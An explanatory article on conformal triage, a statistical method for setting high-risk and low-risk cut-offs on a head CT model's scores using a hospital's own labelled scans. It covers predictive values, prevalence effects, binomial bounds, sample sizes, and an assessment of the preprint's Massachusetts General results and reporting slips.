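# Conformal triage for head CT scans: the method of Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues for deploying medical imaging AI

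## Sorting head CT scans into three groups, and the errors that matter

Conformal triage is a statistical method for deploying an existing medical imaging model in a particular hospital. The model gives each scan a score, and the method uses a batch of the hospital's own recent scans, with known diagnoses, to choose two cut-offs on that score. Scans above the upper cut-off go into a high-risk group, and scans below the lower one go into a low-risk group. The model makes no prediction for scans in between. The hospital decides beforehand how large an error rate it will accept in each of these two groups. "Conformal" comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that attach error guarantees to a model's outputs without depending on how the model works internally.

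The method comes from *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, a February 2024 preprint by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and eight colleagues. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Michael Jordan and Jitendra Malik were at Berkeley, and Stephen Bates was at MIT. The other six, including Synho Do and the neuroradiologist Stuart Pomerantz, worked at Massachusetts General Hospital or the hospital system it belongs to. The hospital researchers already had a head CT model and a hand-made rule for sorting its output into three groups, and the statisticians had a general technique for choosing cut-offs with a guarantee.

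Imaging models tend to do worse in the clinic than in the studies that introduced them, and this familiar problem brought Angelopoulos and his colleagues together. Patients at the new site may be older or sicker, the disease may be rarer, and the scanners and scanning protocols may differ. Performance can be worse from the first day or decline gradually. In *State of the AI* (2026), Cook, Klug and colleagues, who monitor 17 radiology algorithms developed in-house at the Mayo Clinic, list new scanners and changed acquisition settings among the causes. The *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, adds changes in clinical practice and in the patients. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review from 2022, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison between a model's performance at home and at an outside institution. The drop was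 usually fairly mild, averaging 6% and staying at or below 10% in 60 of the 77, but the largest was 44%. A hospital about to start using a model does not know where in that range it will fall.

Hospitals often cannot use the obvious remedy of retraining the model on local scans. A hospital usually cannot alter a commercial product it licenses, and even a hospital that owns its model needs many labelled scans to retrain it. Lee, Yune and colleagues at Massachusetts General, who developed the original head CT model, called collecting and labelling very large data sets "expensive, time consuming, and often infeasible" in *Explainable, Radiologist Mimicking, Deep-Learning for Detection of Acute Intracranial Haemorrhage*. Conformal triage changes only the cut-offs, which takes far fewer labelled scans.

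Angelopoulos and colleagues have two main uses in mind. Radiologists could read the high-risk scans first, and the hospital could prepare low-risk patients for discharge. The second use requires the low-risk label to be much more reliable.

### A hemorrhage detector that picked up more than hemorrhage

The model began as a detector of intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Its developers chose hemorrhage because it can kill quickly and because many hospitals have no neuroradiologist on hand at night or on weekends.

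A head CT is a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices, each 5 mm thick in this case. Five neuroradiologists labelled the slices of 904 scans for the presence and type of bleeding. The team then took four image-recognition networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on these slices. A slice's score is the average of the four networks' probabilities, adjusted using the slices above and below it. The model gives each slice a score between 0 and 1, so a separate rule is needed to turn those scores into a verdict on the whole scan.

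In *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023) first ran the model on a month of emergency head CTs. The high-scoring scans included bleeds, as intended, but also diffuse brain swelling and masses pressing on the surrounding tissue, which nobody had trained the model on. The researchers attributed this to transfer learning, in which features learned for one task are useful for another, and widened the target accordingly. From here on, an abnormal scan means a head CT that shows intracranial hemorrhage or another urgent intracranial abnormality.

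The widened target still leaves out ischemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery. Yoon and colleagues excluded acute ischemia because the model, a hemorrhage detector, does not detect it. Early on, such a stroke may be invisible on CT even to an expert. The exclusion is reasonable for a study, but a clinician who sees the words "low-risk" on a screen needs to know about it.

### The hand-set rule and its test on 1,000 scans

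Yoon and colleagues based a rule on the same month of scans. An urgent abnormality was very likely when three or more slices scored at least 0.9, so they defined those scans as high-risk. An abnormality was very unlikely when no more than one slice reached 0.6, so they defined those scans as low-risk. They left every other scan undecided, such as one with two slices at 0.95 and the rest near zero. A scan with a single slice at 0.99 and the rest near zero is low-risk, because one suspicious slice counts as noise under the rule. This guards against false alarms from stray artifacts, but it may also miss a bleed so thin that it shows on only one slice.

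Most such algorithms give a yes or a no for every scan, so an undecided group was somewhat unusual. In a companion piece, *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare* (Chua, Kim and colleagues, 2023), Do's group had argued that users should understand how much confidence each prediction deserves.

Yoon and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 consecutive head CTs, from 857 patients, sent to the emergency neuroradiology service. They compared its output with the ordinary clinical readings of the neuroradiologists, who did not know the algorithm's results.

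| Group | Scans | Abnormal | Not abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 103 | 94 | 9 |
| Low-risk | 729 | 43 | 686 |
| Undecided | 168 | 54 | 114 |
| All | 1,000 | 191 | 809 |

Five quantities follow from this table, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk scans that are abnormal: 94 of 103, or 91%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of low-risk scans that are free of urgent abnormality: 686 of 729, or 94%.
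- Prevalence is the share of all scans that are abnormal: 191 of 1,000, or 19%.
- The abstention rate is the share of all scans left undecided: 168 of 1,000, or 17%.
- The missed share is the share of all abnormal scans that land in the low-risk group: 43 of 191, or 23%.

Yoon and colleagues give the PPV and NPV in their abstract. They do not report the missed share, so readers have to calculate it from the counts.

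The counts depend on which findings are considered abnormal. The 54 abnormal scans in the undecided group include six with non-urgent masses, which did not count as misses in the low-risk group. Excluding such masses throughout leaves 48 abnormal undecided scans and 185 abnormal scans in all, and the missed share is still 23%. Strokes make more difference, because the low-risk group included 27 scans with recent ischemic infarcts that were not counted as errors. Counting them would raise the share of abnormal scans in that group from 6% to nearly 10%.

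Abstaining can also be risky. About half of the undecided scans were either normal or showed only changes from earlier surgery, but nearly a third were abnormal. Of the patients in this group, 9.0% died within 30 days, compared with 9.5% in the high-risk group and 3.0% in the low-risk group. Yoon and colleagues recommend that someone trained read the undecided scans immediately.

### Three "false negative" figures from one table

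Suppose a hospital administrator asks for the rule's false-negative rate. The table supports three answers.

| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 43 of 729 low-risk scans | 6% | How often a low-risk label is wrong |
| 43 of 191 abnormal scans | 23% | How often an abnormal scan gets a low-risk label |
| 43 of 137 abnormal scans that received a decision | 31% | The same, leaving out the undecided scans |

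The percentages all have the same 43 scans as the numerator, but their denominators differ, so they are useful to different people. The 6%, which is 100% minus the NPV, matters to a doctor holding a low-risk scan. The 23% matters to a patient who has a bleed and wonders whether the system will catch it.

The 31% is a less useful measure because it can rise without any more patients being wrongly cleared. If the rule had left 40 of the 94 correctly flagged abnormal scans undecided, it would still have put 43 abnormal scans in the low-risk group, and the missed share would have stayed at 23%. But the 31% would have risen to 44% (43 of 97). This matters because Angelopoulos and colleagues state the formal goal of their method in terms of this measure, while the guarantee they describe in words concerns the NPV.

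In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish the two kinds of error rate behind the 6% and the 23%. In their study of lung cancer patients, "event prevalence among released cases" is the share of cleared patients who have the event, and "event-release risk" is the share of patients with the event whom the system clears. They report both because a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

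Low prevalence is the usual way for that to happen. When few scans are abnormal, nearly any large group of scans will be mostly normal, so a high NPV comes cheap. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three hemorrhage detectors on 3,902 emergency head CTs at a Stockholm hospital, where 4.5% of the scans showed a bleed. One product had an NPV of 98.2%. It also missed 68 of the 176 bleeds, or 39%. A program that called every scan negative without looking at it would have had an NPV of 95.5% there, so most of that impressive figure came from the patients. (The best of the three products, Aidoc's, missed 17 bleeds, and its NPV was 99.5%. Between 39% missed and 10% missed, the NPV moved by 1.3 percentage points.)

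The same effect would apply to the hand-set rule. At Massachusetts General, the rule puts 22.5% of abnormal scans and 84.8% of the others in the low-risk group. At a hospital with Stockholm's prevalence, 45 of every 1,000 scans would be abnormal. If the rule's rates stayed the same, about 10 of those 45 would be among roughly 820 low-risk scans. The NPV would rise from 94% to almost 99% even though the rule had not improved. The PPV would fall from 91% to about 68%, because the rate of false alarms would be the same but there would be far fewer true ones.

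At a higher prevalence, such as the 62.7% at the referral center described in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the NPV would drop to about 69%. The missed share stays at 23% at each of these prevalences. Real hospitals would also differ in the kinds of abnormality they see, which would change the missed share too. But differences in prevalence alone make one hospital's predictive values a poor forecast of another's.

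### What the rule missed

Whether a missed share of 23% is alarming depends on what the rule missed. Of the 43 scans, 41 showed bleeding. The other two showed masses in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, that partly blocked a fluid-filled space called the fourth ventricle.

Most of the bleeds were very small. Many entries in the case list use words like "trace" and "small", one collection of blood was just 2 mm thick, and several entries appear to be follow-up scans of bleeds that the doctors already knew about. But one patient had a subdural hematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and its outer covering, up to 6 mm thick. In the 2022 preprint, Yoon and colleagues wrote that 39 of the 41 had "only very small areas of hemorrhage". In the published paper, they say only that 39 of the 41 had no mass effect, meaning that the blood was not visibly pushing on the brain, which fits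 the case list better.

A patient with a low-risk scan may still be ill. In the low-risk group, the hospital admitted 43% of patients, and 4% had a neurosurgical procedure.

Yoon and colleagues concluded that trained readers should still review every low-risk scan promptly, because small bleeds turn up in that group. They suggested that the low-risk label could prompt the radiologist to look for something subtle. With this review in place, an abnormal scan in the low-risk group means a delay, and a radiologist may well catch it within hours. If the hospital instead sends low-risk patients home based on the label, the same scan is a missed diagnosis, and the 23% figure becomes a serious concern.

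The rule did well, but it was designed for one model at one hospital. A neuroradiologist chose its slice counts (three and one) and thresholds (0.9 and 0.6) by looking at the model's output on local scans, and Yoon and colleagues note that they had a limited number of cases to work from. Another model would need different numbers, and this one might too if the scanner or the patients changed. In the larger of the two data sets in the 2024 preprint, the rule's PPV was only 0.70. The rule also can't be adjusted to meet a chosen error limit. A hospital that wants at most 2% abnormal scans in its low-risk group would have to find an expert willing to start over. Angelopoulos and colleagues wanted a procedure that any hospital could run on its own labelled scans, for whatever error limits it chose, without an expert designing the thresholds by hand.

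## Setting the two thresholds from a hospital's own scans

The hospital uses its batch of recent labelled scans, called the calibration set, only to choose the thresholds. Before starting, it sets an error limit, α, for each group, such as 5% abnormal scans in the low-risk group. It also picks a failure probability, δ, because the calibration set may by chance contain too few hard cases, which would make a threshold look safer than it is. With δ at 0.1, the hospital accepts a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit.

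The rest is counting:

1. Combine the slice scores of each calibration scan into one score for the whole scan.
2. For the high-risk group, start at a high threshold fixed in advance. Count the calibration scans that score at or above it, and count the errors among them, meaning the scans that are not abnormal.
3. From those two counts, compute an upper confidence bound on the group's true error rate.
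4. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold a notch and repeat. At the first threshold where the bound exceeds the limit, stop and keep the last one that passed.
5. Find the low-risk threshold the same way from the other end. Start low, count the scans at or below the threshold, treat the abnormal ones as errors, and move up.

Each search has its own chance δ of going wrong. If the hospital wants both guarantees to hold with a total failure probability of δ, it runs each search with δ/2.

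Statisticians call this approach selective classification, because the model predicts only when its prediction is likely enough to be right. The search comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which describes a general method for tuning a trained model until it meets an error limit.

### One score per scan

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried three ways of turning slice scores into a scan score. They used isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as the model's output rises, logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and a thresholding classifier. All three worked reasonably well, and the researchers focus on the thresholding classifier in the preprint because it is the simplest.

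The guarantee holds even if the scan score isn't an accurate probability, because the procedure counts the actual errors above each threshold. A score of 0.8, for example, may correspond to a 50% chance of an abnormality. But a poor score makes the method less useful. If the scores were random, the low-risk group would be about as abnormal as the hospital's scans in general. At the 19% prevalence in the test of the hand-set rule, a search with a 5% limit would almost certainly leave every scan undecided.

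The candidate thresholds usually form an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, which leaves few useful thresholds if the scores bunch together. In one *Learn then Test* experiment, every score from a detector of unusual images lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so only 9 of 1,000 thresholds fell in that range. Angelopoulos and colleagues had to rescale the scores by hand.

### The upper bound, and two slips in the preprint

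Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the formula for the bound. Let n(λ) be the number of calibration scans in the group at threshold λ, and k(λ) the number of errors among them. Then

R⁺(λ) = the largest r for which P( Bin(n(λ), r) ≤ k(λ) ) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, r) is the number of errors in n independent scans when each has probability r of being an error. The bound is therefore the highest error rate at which so few errors would still turn up with probability δ or more. For the high-risk group, the chosen threshold is

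λ̂ = the smallest λ for which R⁺(λ′) ≤ α at every λ′ ≥ λ

(Angelopoulos and Bates write the error rate in the place where k(λ) stands here, but the binomial distribution needs the count.)

The hand-set rule's results show how large the margin can be when δ is 0.1. Its low-risk group had 43 errors in 729 scans, or 5.9%, and the upper bound is about 7.2%. Its high-risk group was smaller, with 9 errors in 103 scans, or 8.7%, and its margin is wider, with an upper bound of about 13.4%.

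The formula in the triage preprint by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses the share of correct predictions where it should use the share of errors, so a hospital that copies it will get wrong answers. The hospital will soon notice, because a group of predictions that is 98% correct gets an upper bound of at least 98% on its error rate, and every good threshold is rejected.

The other slip is more dangerous because its results look plausible. The preprint's formula uses n, the size of the whole calibration set, as the number of trials, when it should use the number of scans in the group. Suppose 100 of 3,000 calibration scans are in the high-risk group and 2 of those are errors. The correct 90% upper bound is about 5.2%. Using 3,000 as the number of trials treats the 2% error rate as if it came from 3,000 scans, which lowers the bound to about 2.4%. A hospital with a 3% limit would then accept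 a threshold that its data do not support.

The preprint's formula correctly divides by the number of scans in the group, so the procedure limits the share of errors within each group. This is the guarantee on PPV and NPV that the preprint describes in words.

### Why the search stops at the first failure

Testing many thresholds on the same data normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If a hospital tested 20 thresholds that all broke the limit, and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 88%. In practice the chance is lower because neighboring thresholds share most of their scans, so the tests are far from independent, but it can still be well above 10%.

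The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. It is simple but requires more scans. With δ at 0.1 and 1,000 thresholds, a group with no errors would need 180 scans to meet a 5% limit, compared with 45 for a single test.

*Learn then Test* avoids this problem with fixed sequence testing, an older technique from medical statistics. The hospital sets the order of the thresholds before it looks at the calibration data, tests each one with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The search can accept a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the order wrongly passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, and if that threshold fails, no later ones are tested. So the whole search has a failure probability of at most δ, however many thresholds are on the grid.

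The hospital has to stop at the first failure, even though the error rate in a group can rise and then fall again as the threshold moves. If it skipped over failures and took the loosest threshold that passed, each bad threshold would have its own chance of passing by luck, and the argument would no longer work.

Any order fixed in advance gives a valid guarantee, but a poor order wastes data because the search fails early. Starting from the extreme scores makes sense because errors should be rarest there.

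### How many scans it takes

If a group has no errors, the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n), which makes the minimum sample size easy to calculate. Errors quickly increase that minimum. The table shows how many scans a group needs when δ is 0.1.

| Errors in the group | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 230 | 2,302 |
| 1 | 77 | 388 | 3,889 |
| 2 | 105 | 531 | 5,321 |

Using δ/2 for a joint guarantee raises the top row to 59, 299 and 2,995. The number of scans needed also grows steeply as the observed error rate approaches the limit. For example, a group with 4% errors needs more than 800 scans to meet a 5% limit.

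These counts include only scans in the group, so the calibration set has to be larger. The hand-set rule put about 10% of scans in the high-risk group and 73% in the low-risk group. At those rates, a hospital would need to label about 440 consecutive scans to get 45 high-risk ones, and about 3,160 to get 2,302 low-risk ones.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) describes a newer method with a weaker guarantee. It limits the average error over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, instead of requiring that the limit hold for at least 90% of them. With 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Learn then Test was highly conservative. The new method was slightly below its 90% accuracy target, or slightly above it with a small correction. The correction relies on a resampling estimate that does not yet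 have a proof. An average guarantee may be good enough for ordering a radiologist's reading list. But a hospital that discharges patients calibrates once and must then use the thresholds it got, so the stronger guarantee seems worth the extra scans there.

### Where the search starts, and what happens if the thresholds cross

Taken literally, the formula starts the high-risk search at a score of 1, where there may be no scans. With fewer than 45 scans, the bound is above 5% even with no errors, so a search with a 5% limit would fail at its first step and leave the group empty. In their selective classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold with fewer than 25 cases. That was enough for their 15% limit, but 25 scans with no errors give a bound of 8.8%, so a hospital with a 5% limit needs a larger minimum.

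Starting with the minimum number of scans is also unwise. Suppose the true error rate at the starting threshold is 2%, well below a 5% limit. A group of 45 scans would have at least one error about 60% of the time, which would end the search. A group of 200 scans would pass about 79% of the time. The hospital can use older scans, such as those it used to fit the score, to choose a starting point. It must not choose one by looking for a threshold with few calibration errors. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points if the user divides δ among them.

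With loose limits, the two searches can set the low-risk threshold above the high-risk one. If the high-risk threshold falls to 0.3 and the low-risk threshold rises to 0.5, for example, a scan that scores 0.4 qualifies for both groups, and there is no undecided group. In the preprint's results, such scans appear to get the high-risk label, since the PPV does not change when the NPV target does.

The guarantee still holds, because fixed sequence testing certifies every threshold that passed, not only the last one. The hospital could use any single cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5 and meet both limits, as long as both searches had tested it. It may use the calibration data to choose among them. A lower cut-off sends more scans to the front of the queue, and a higher one clears more patients. The hospital could also choose to leave some scans undecided.

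### What the guarantee assumes

The preprint assumes only that the scans are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The binomial bound also requires each scan to be an independent draw from the population the hospital will serve, as Angelopoulos and Bates state.

Repeat scans of the same patient are not independent. In an extreme case, 45 calibration scans come from nine patients with five scans each, and the model gets all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. If it fails on 5% of patients, the chance of seeing no errors is 63%, rather than the 10% calculated for independent scans. Real data are less extreme, but the 1,000 scans used to test the hand-set rule came from 857 patients. A hospital could keep one scan per patient, although the calibration set would then underrepresent follow-up scans.

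The scans also have to come from the population the model will be used on. For emergency patients, the hospital should calibrate on recent emergency scans from the same scanners. When the patients or equipment change, the guarantee no longer applies and the hospital has to calibrate again. Even with a perfect sample, the limit applies only to each group as a whole. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors could fall in one kind of case or patient.

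The scan score must be fitted on scans that are not used for calibration. A score fitted to the calibration scans will rank those scans better than it ranks future ones, so the error counts will be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues fitted their score on 3,000 scans and evaluated it on others, but they do not mention a separate batch for choosing the thresholds. The bias is probably small for a logistic curve, which has few adjustable numbers, and could be larger for isotonic regression, which is more flexible.

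When the important cases are rare, splitting the data leaves few of them in each part. Li and colleagues had 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. They used 31 patients to adjust the scores for prevalence, 31 to set thresholds and 61 for evaluation. Their method was related to conformal triage, and the version with a separate threshold for each outcome needed at least nine deaths among the 31 patients used to set thresholds before it could clear anyone. On average, a random split would put about seven deaths in that group, and about 77% of splits would put fewer than nine there.

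### How this differs from ordinary conformal prediction

Li and colleagues built their triage rule on ordinary conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible labels for each case. The method gives every calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The cut-off is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores, which puts about 1 − α of them at or below it. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score would be at or below the cut-off. These sets contain the true label at least 1 − α of the time, averaged over all cases.

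Head CT triage has only two labels, so a prediction set can contain "abnormal", "not abnormal", both or neither. A set with both labels always includes the correct one but doesn't help a doctor. These sets count toward the 1 − α coverage, so the guarantee can hold even when the single-label predictions are poor.

*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts early birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. Coverage was close to the intended 90%, but 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both outcomes and only 27.3% contained one. Sets with both outcomes cannot be wrong, so all the errors, about 10% of cases, must have been among the single-outcome predictions, making roughly 37% of those wrong.

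Conformal triage counts errors only among the scans that would receive a given label, so undecided scans cannot lower the measured error rate. It does this without building label sets.

### The three uses

Angelopoulos and colleagues name three uses, which differ in the limit the hospital tightens.

A hospital tightens the limit on abnormal scans in the low-risk group for rule-out triage, which is used to discharge patients, and the limit on false alarms in the high-risk group for rule-in triage, which is used to order the reading list. Each of these uses needs only one threshold, and the search for it can use the full δ. For the third use, called real-time triage in the preprint, the hospital sets both limits and leaves scans between the two thresholds undecided. The preprint's plots use limits of 30% for the high-risk group and 5% for the low-risk group, because reading a scan early unnecessarily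 does less harm than missing a bleed.

The procedure doesn't guarantee high sensitivity or specificity, although the preprint also describes real-time triage as assuring both. Tightening the low-risk limit makes the low-risk label more reliable, usually by moving scans into the undecided group, but it doesn't ensure that the model flags most abnormal scans.

Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the calibration set need not be very large unless the limits are stringent, as they would have to be for discharge. At a limit of 5%, a low-risk group of 729 scans could include about 36 abnormal ones, which is hard to accept if nobody reads the scans before the patients go home. At 0.1%, the group could include at most one, but to certify that limit the hospital would need at least 2,302 low-risk calibration scans with none labelled abnormal, even by mistake.

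## What the test at Massachusetts General Hospital showed

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on two series of old head CTs from Massachusetts General. The hospital had also supplied the model's training scans, and its neuroradiologist had designed the hand-set rule. The "setting different from the training environment" in their abstract means other scans from the same hospital. Nobody tested the method at a second site or used it on live patients, so the results show how well it sorts stored scans, but not whether it speeds up treatment or makes discharge safer.

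### Two series with different labels

The curated series consists of 827 consecutive scans. A neuroradiologist with more than 30 years of experience scrutinized them and decided which were abnormal.

The routine series is much larger, with 9,122 consecutive scans, and its labels come from the radiology reports. A program searched each report for fixed word patterns, and a senior neuroradiologist then checked the output. This check can correct the program's misreading of a report, but a scan with a bleed that the original radiologist missed would probably still be labeled normal. Angelopoulos and colleagues also marked the scans where the radiologist had been unsure or had written an unclear report, and they plotted the results with and without these scans.

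Angelopoulos and colleagues fitted the scan score on 3,000 routine scans and tested the procedure on the other 6,122 and on the whole curated series. They also set the thresholds on routine scans, so the curated series shows how the procedure performs when a hospital calibrates on one set of scans and applies the thresholds to another.

### Results with both targets at 95%

The preprint gives results for 40 combinations of PPV and NPV targets, each with the three ways of computing a scan score. The table below shows the combination with both targets at 95%, along with the hand-set rule.

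| Version | Routine: NPV | Routine: PPV | Routine: undecided | Curated: NPV | Curated: PPV | Curated: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 94.2% | 93.3% | 3.4% | 87.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Logistic | 94.7% | 100% | 8.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 13.9% |
| Threshold | 96.3% | 100% | 22.5% | 94.2% | 100% | 28.9% |
| Hand-set rule | 96% | 70% | 14% | 94% | 92% | 17% |

The perfect PPVs of the logistic and threshold versions mean very little, because their high-risk groups were empty or nearly empty. This is clear from the results with the NPV target lowered to 90% and the PPV target kept at 95%. Both versions left no scans undecided, and their NPV on the curated series was 79.2%. Putting all 827 scans in the low-risk group would give the same NPV if 172 of them were abnormal, which is also the number implied by the isotonic version's figures. The 100% PPV is presumably a default value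 for an empty group.

The isotonic version did flag 43 curated scans as high-risk, all of them abnormal, and roughly 190 routine scans, of which 93.3% were abnormal. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that results at such strict targets are unstable because they involve so few scans. They also note that abnormal scans are too rare in their data to calibrate a very stringent PPV.

### Did every setting meet its guarantee?

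Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the calibrated procedure achieved the desired guarantee "for all settings". But in the table, even for the routine series, the isotonic version missed both 95% targets and the logistic version missed the NPV target. The shortfalls are small and may be noise in the test sample.

Noise is a good explanation for two of the three. If the logistic version's true NPV were exactly 95%, a test of this size would give 94.7% or less about 15% of the time. The isotonic version's PPV is based on so few scans that a result of 93.3% would also not be unusual.

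The isotonic version's NPV is harder to explain away. Its low-risk group had about 5,700 routine scans, so a 95% NPV allows at most 286 abnormal ones, and there were about 330. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1% of test samples. (Repeat scans of the same patients would make it somewhat more likely.)

The procedure is also supposed to leave a safety margin. If all 3,000 scans served as the calibration set and the failure probability, δ, was 0.1, the isotonic low-risk group would have passed only if at most about 4.4% of its calibration scans were abnormal. In the test, 5.8% were abnormal.

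The isotonic and logistic versions also missed the 96% and 97% NPV targets on the routine series, by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. These results come from mostly the same scans, so they add little independent evidence. The logistic and threshold versions fell short of the 80% and 85% PPV targets by 1 to 3 points, which chance could explain in groups of a few hundred scans. The threshold version met every NPV target on the routine series, but it left far more scans undecided.

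A shortfall is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a bad threshold with probability δ. But the preprint doesn't give the δ used, so readers can't tell how often to expect one. The three versions also appear to share calibration scans, so a single unlucky batch could have affected more than one version.

The researchers may also have chosen the thresholds on the same 3,000 scans they used to fit the score. Such reuse would affect the isotonic version most. That version has the largest NPV shortfall, though this doesn't prove that reuse caused it.

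### The comparison with the hand-set rule

The hand-set rule's PPV fell from 92% on the curated series to 70% on the routine one. Angelopoulos and colleagues blame a change in the patient population for the drop, which they present as the kind of problem their method should solve.

Lower prevalence explains part of the drop in PPV. About 10% of the routine scans were abnormal, compared with 21% of the curated ones. If the rule had treated abnormal and other scans as it did in the 1,000-scan test by Yoon and colleagues, its PPV at 10% prevalence would have been about 83%. The rest of the drop, to 70%, may have occurred because the routine series had more scans that resemble a bleed, such as those with streaks from metal hardware, or because some of the apparent false alarms were real abnormalities that the labels missed.

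Conformal triage performed much like the hand-set rule when its targets were similar. With a PPV target of 70% and an NPV target of 97%, the isotonic version had a PPV of 71.4% and an NPV of 96.4% on the routine series, and it left 11.5% of scans undecided. The hand-set rule had a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 96%, and it left 14% undecided. The similarity is unsurprising, since both use the same model's output.

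Conformal triage has the advantage of letting a hospital change the targets. With targets of 85% PPV and 95% NPV, the isotonic version's PPV rose to 87.5%, its NPV was 94.2%, and only 2.4% of scans were left undecided.

### The low-risk group failed on the curated series

The main failure was on the curated series, which had the best labels. When the target was an NPV of 95%, none of the three versions reached it on these scans. Readers can work out the counts from the preprint's table because the series is small and the rates are precise.

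| Version | Low-risk scans | Abnormal scans among them | Most that a 95% NPV allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 743 | 94 | 37 |
| Logistic | 712 | 76 | 35 |
| Threshold | 588 | 34 | 29 |

Chance could easily explain the threshold version's result, but not those of the other two versions, whose low-risk groups contained more than twice as many abnormal scans as the limit allows.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the method did not control the NPV on this series, although they claim that it does so in all settings. They attribute the failure to the labels, arguing that the routine series has a larger share of negatives because its labels are more likely to miss abnormal scans. A threshold chosen with such labels would look safer than it is.

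Missed abnormalities could produce this result, but to account for the whole difference in prevalence, the routine labels would have to miss about half of all abnormal scans. That seems like a lot for reports written by hospital radiologists, even allowing for subtle bleeds and errors by the program that searched the text. The two series probably also contained different kinds of patients. The hand-set rule's results on the curated series are almost identical to those from the emergency scans of Yoon and colleagues, which suggests that the two groups of patients were similar. The routine series may have included more patients who were less likely to have an urgent abnormality.

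The size of the failure doesn't settle the question. In the isotonic version's low-risk group, 5.8% of routine scans were abnormal. If the model worked equally well on both series and only the prevalence rose from 10% to 21%, that share would rise to about 13%. If the patients were the same and the routine labels missed about half of the abnormal scans at random, the true share would be about 12%. The observed share in the curated series was 12.7%, close to both. (For the logistic and threshold versions, the change in prevalence predicts about 12% and 8%, somewhat worse than the observed 10.7% and 5.8%.)

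The two explanations call for different remedies. If the patients differed, a hospital can fix the problem by calibrating on scans from patients like those it intends to triage. If the labels were wrong, new scans with the same kind of labels won't help, and the good NPVs on the routine series are also misleading, because some of the scans counted as correctly cleared were abnormal.

### The fall from 233 false positives to 8

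According to the abstract, conformal triage reduced false positives "from 233 (45%) to 8 (5%)" while abstaining on only 14% of scans. The percentages are shares of the flagged scans, so dividing each count by its percentage gives roughly how many scans the model flagged in each case.

| | Flagged scans | False positives | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | about 518 | 233 | about 285 |
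| Conformal triage | about 160 | 8 | about 152 |

The number of abnormal scans flagged therefore fell by nearly half. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from flagging far fewer scans. That may be worthwhile for a radiologist's reading list, which too many false alarms would make useless, but about 133 abnormal scans were no longer moved to the front of the queue. Some may have gone into the undecided group and others into the low-risk group, where the delay could be more serious, but the headline doesn't include the split.

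The starting point of 233 comes from labelling every scan using the same model with a single cut-off, set so that the NPV is 95%. It is not the hand-set rule's result either. Angelopoulos and colleagues put the PPV of that cut-off at 55%. Raising the cut-off would also have removed many of the false alarms, but would have lowered the NPV if every scan still had to be labelled. The undecided group lets the hospital flag fewer scans without declaring all the others low-risk.

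It is also unclear which scans the headline describes. The roughly 285 true positives exceed the 172 abnormal scans in the curated series, so the false-positive counts must come from the routine series. But the 14% abstention rate matches neither series at the settings named in the text, which are the logistic version with a 90% PPV target and a 95% NPV target. At those settings, the tables show 4.8% undecided on the routine series and 8.2% on the curated one.

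Among the calibrated versions, the closest match to the 14% is the logistic one on the curated series with both targets at 95%, which left 13.9% of scans undecided. That would be an odd result to highlight, because this version appears to have flagged no curated scans and 10.7% of its low-risk group was abnormal. The 14% also matches the hand-set rule's abstention rate on the routine series, so it may have come from there.

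A second figure has a similar problem. In their main text, Angelopoulos and colleagues cite the routine table when they say that the isotonic version can guarantee a PPV and an NPV of at least 95% with only 4.9% of scans undecided, but the figure in that table is 3.4%. The curated table has 4.96%, with an NPV of 87.3%. The isotonic version did not reach an NPV of 95% at this setting in either series.

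### What happened after the preprint

Angelopoulos and colleagues do not seem to have published the work in a journal, and Li and colleagues were still citing the preprint in May 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on head CTs from another hospital. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the model outputs and labels are public, so other researchers could rerun the analysis with a stated δ and a separate calibration set without the images.

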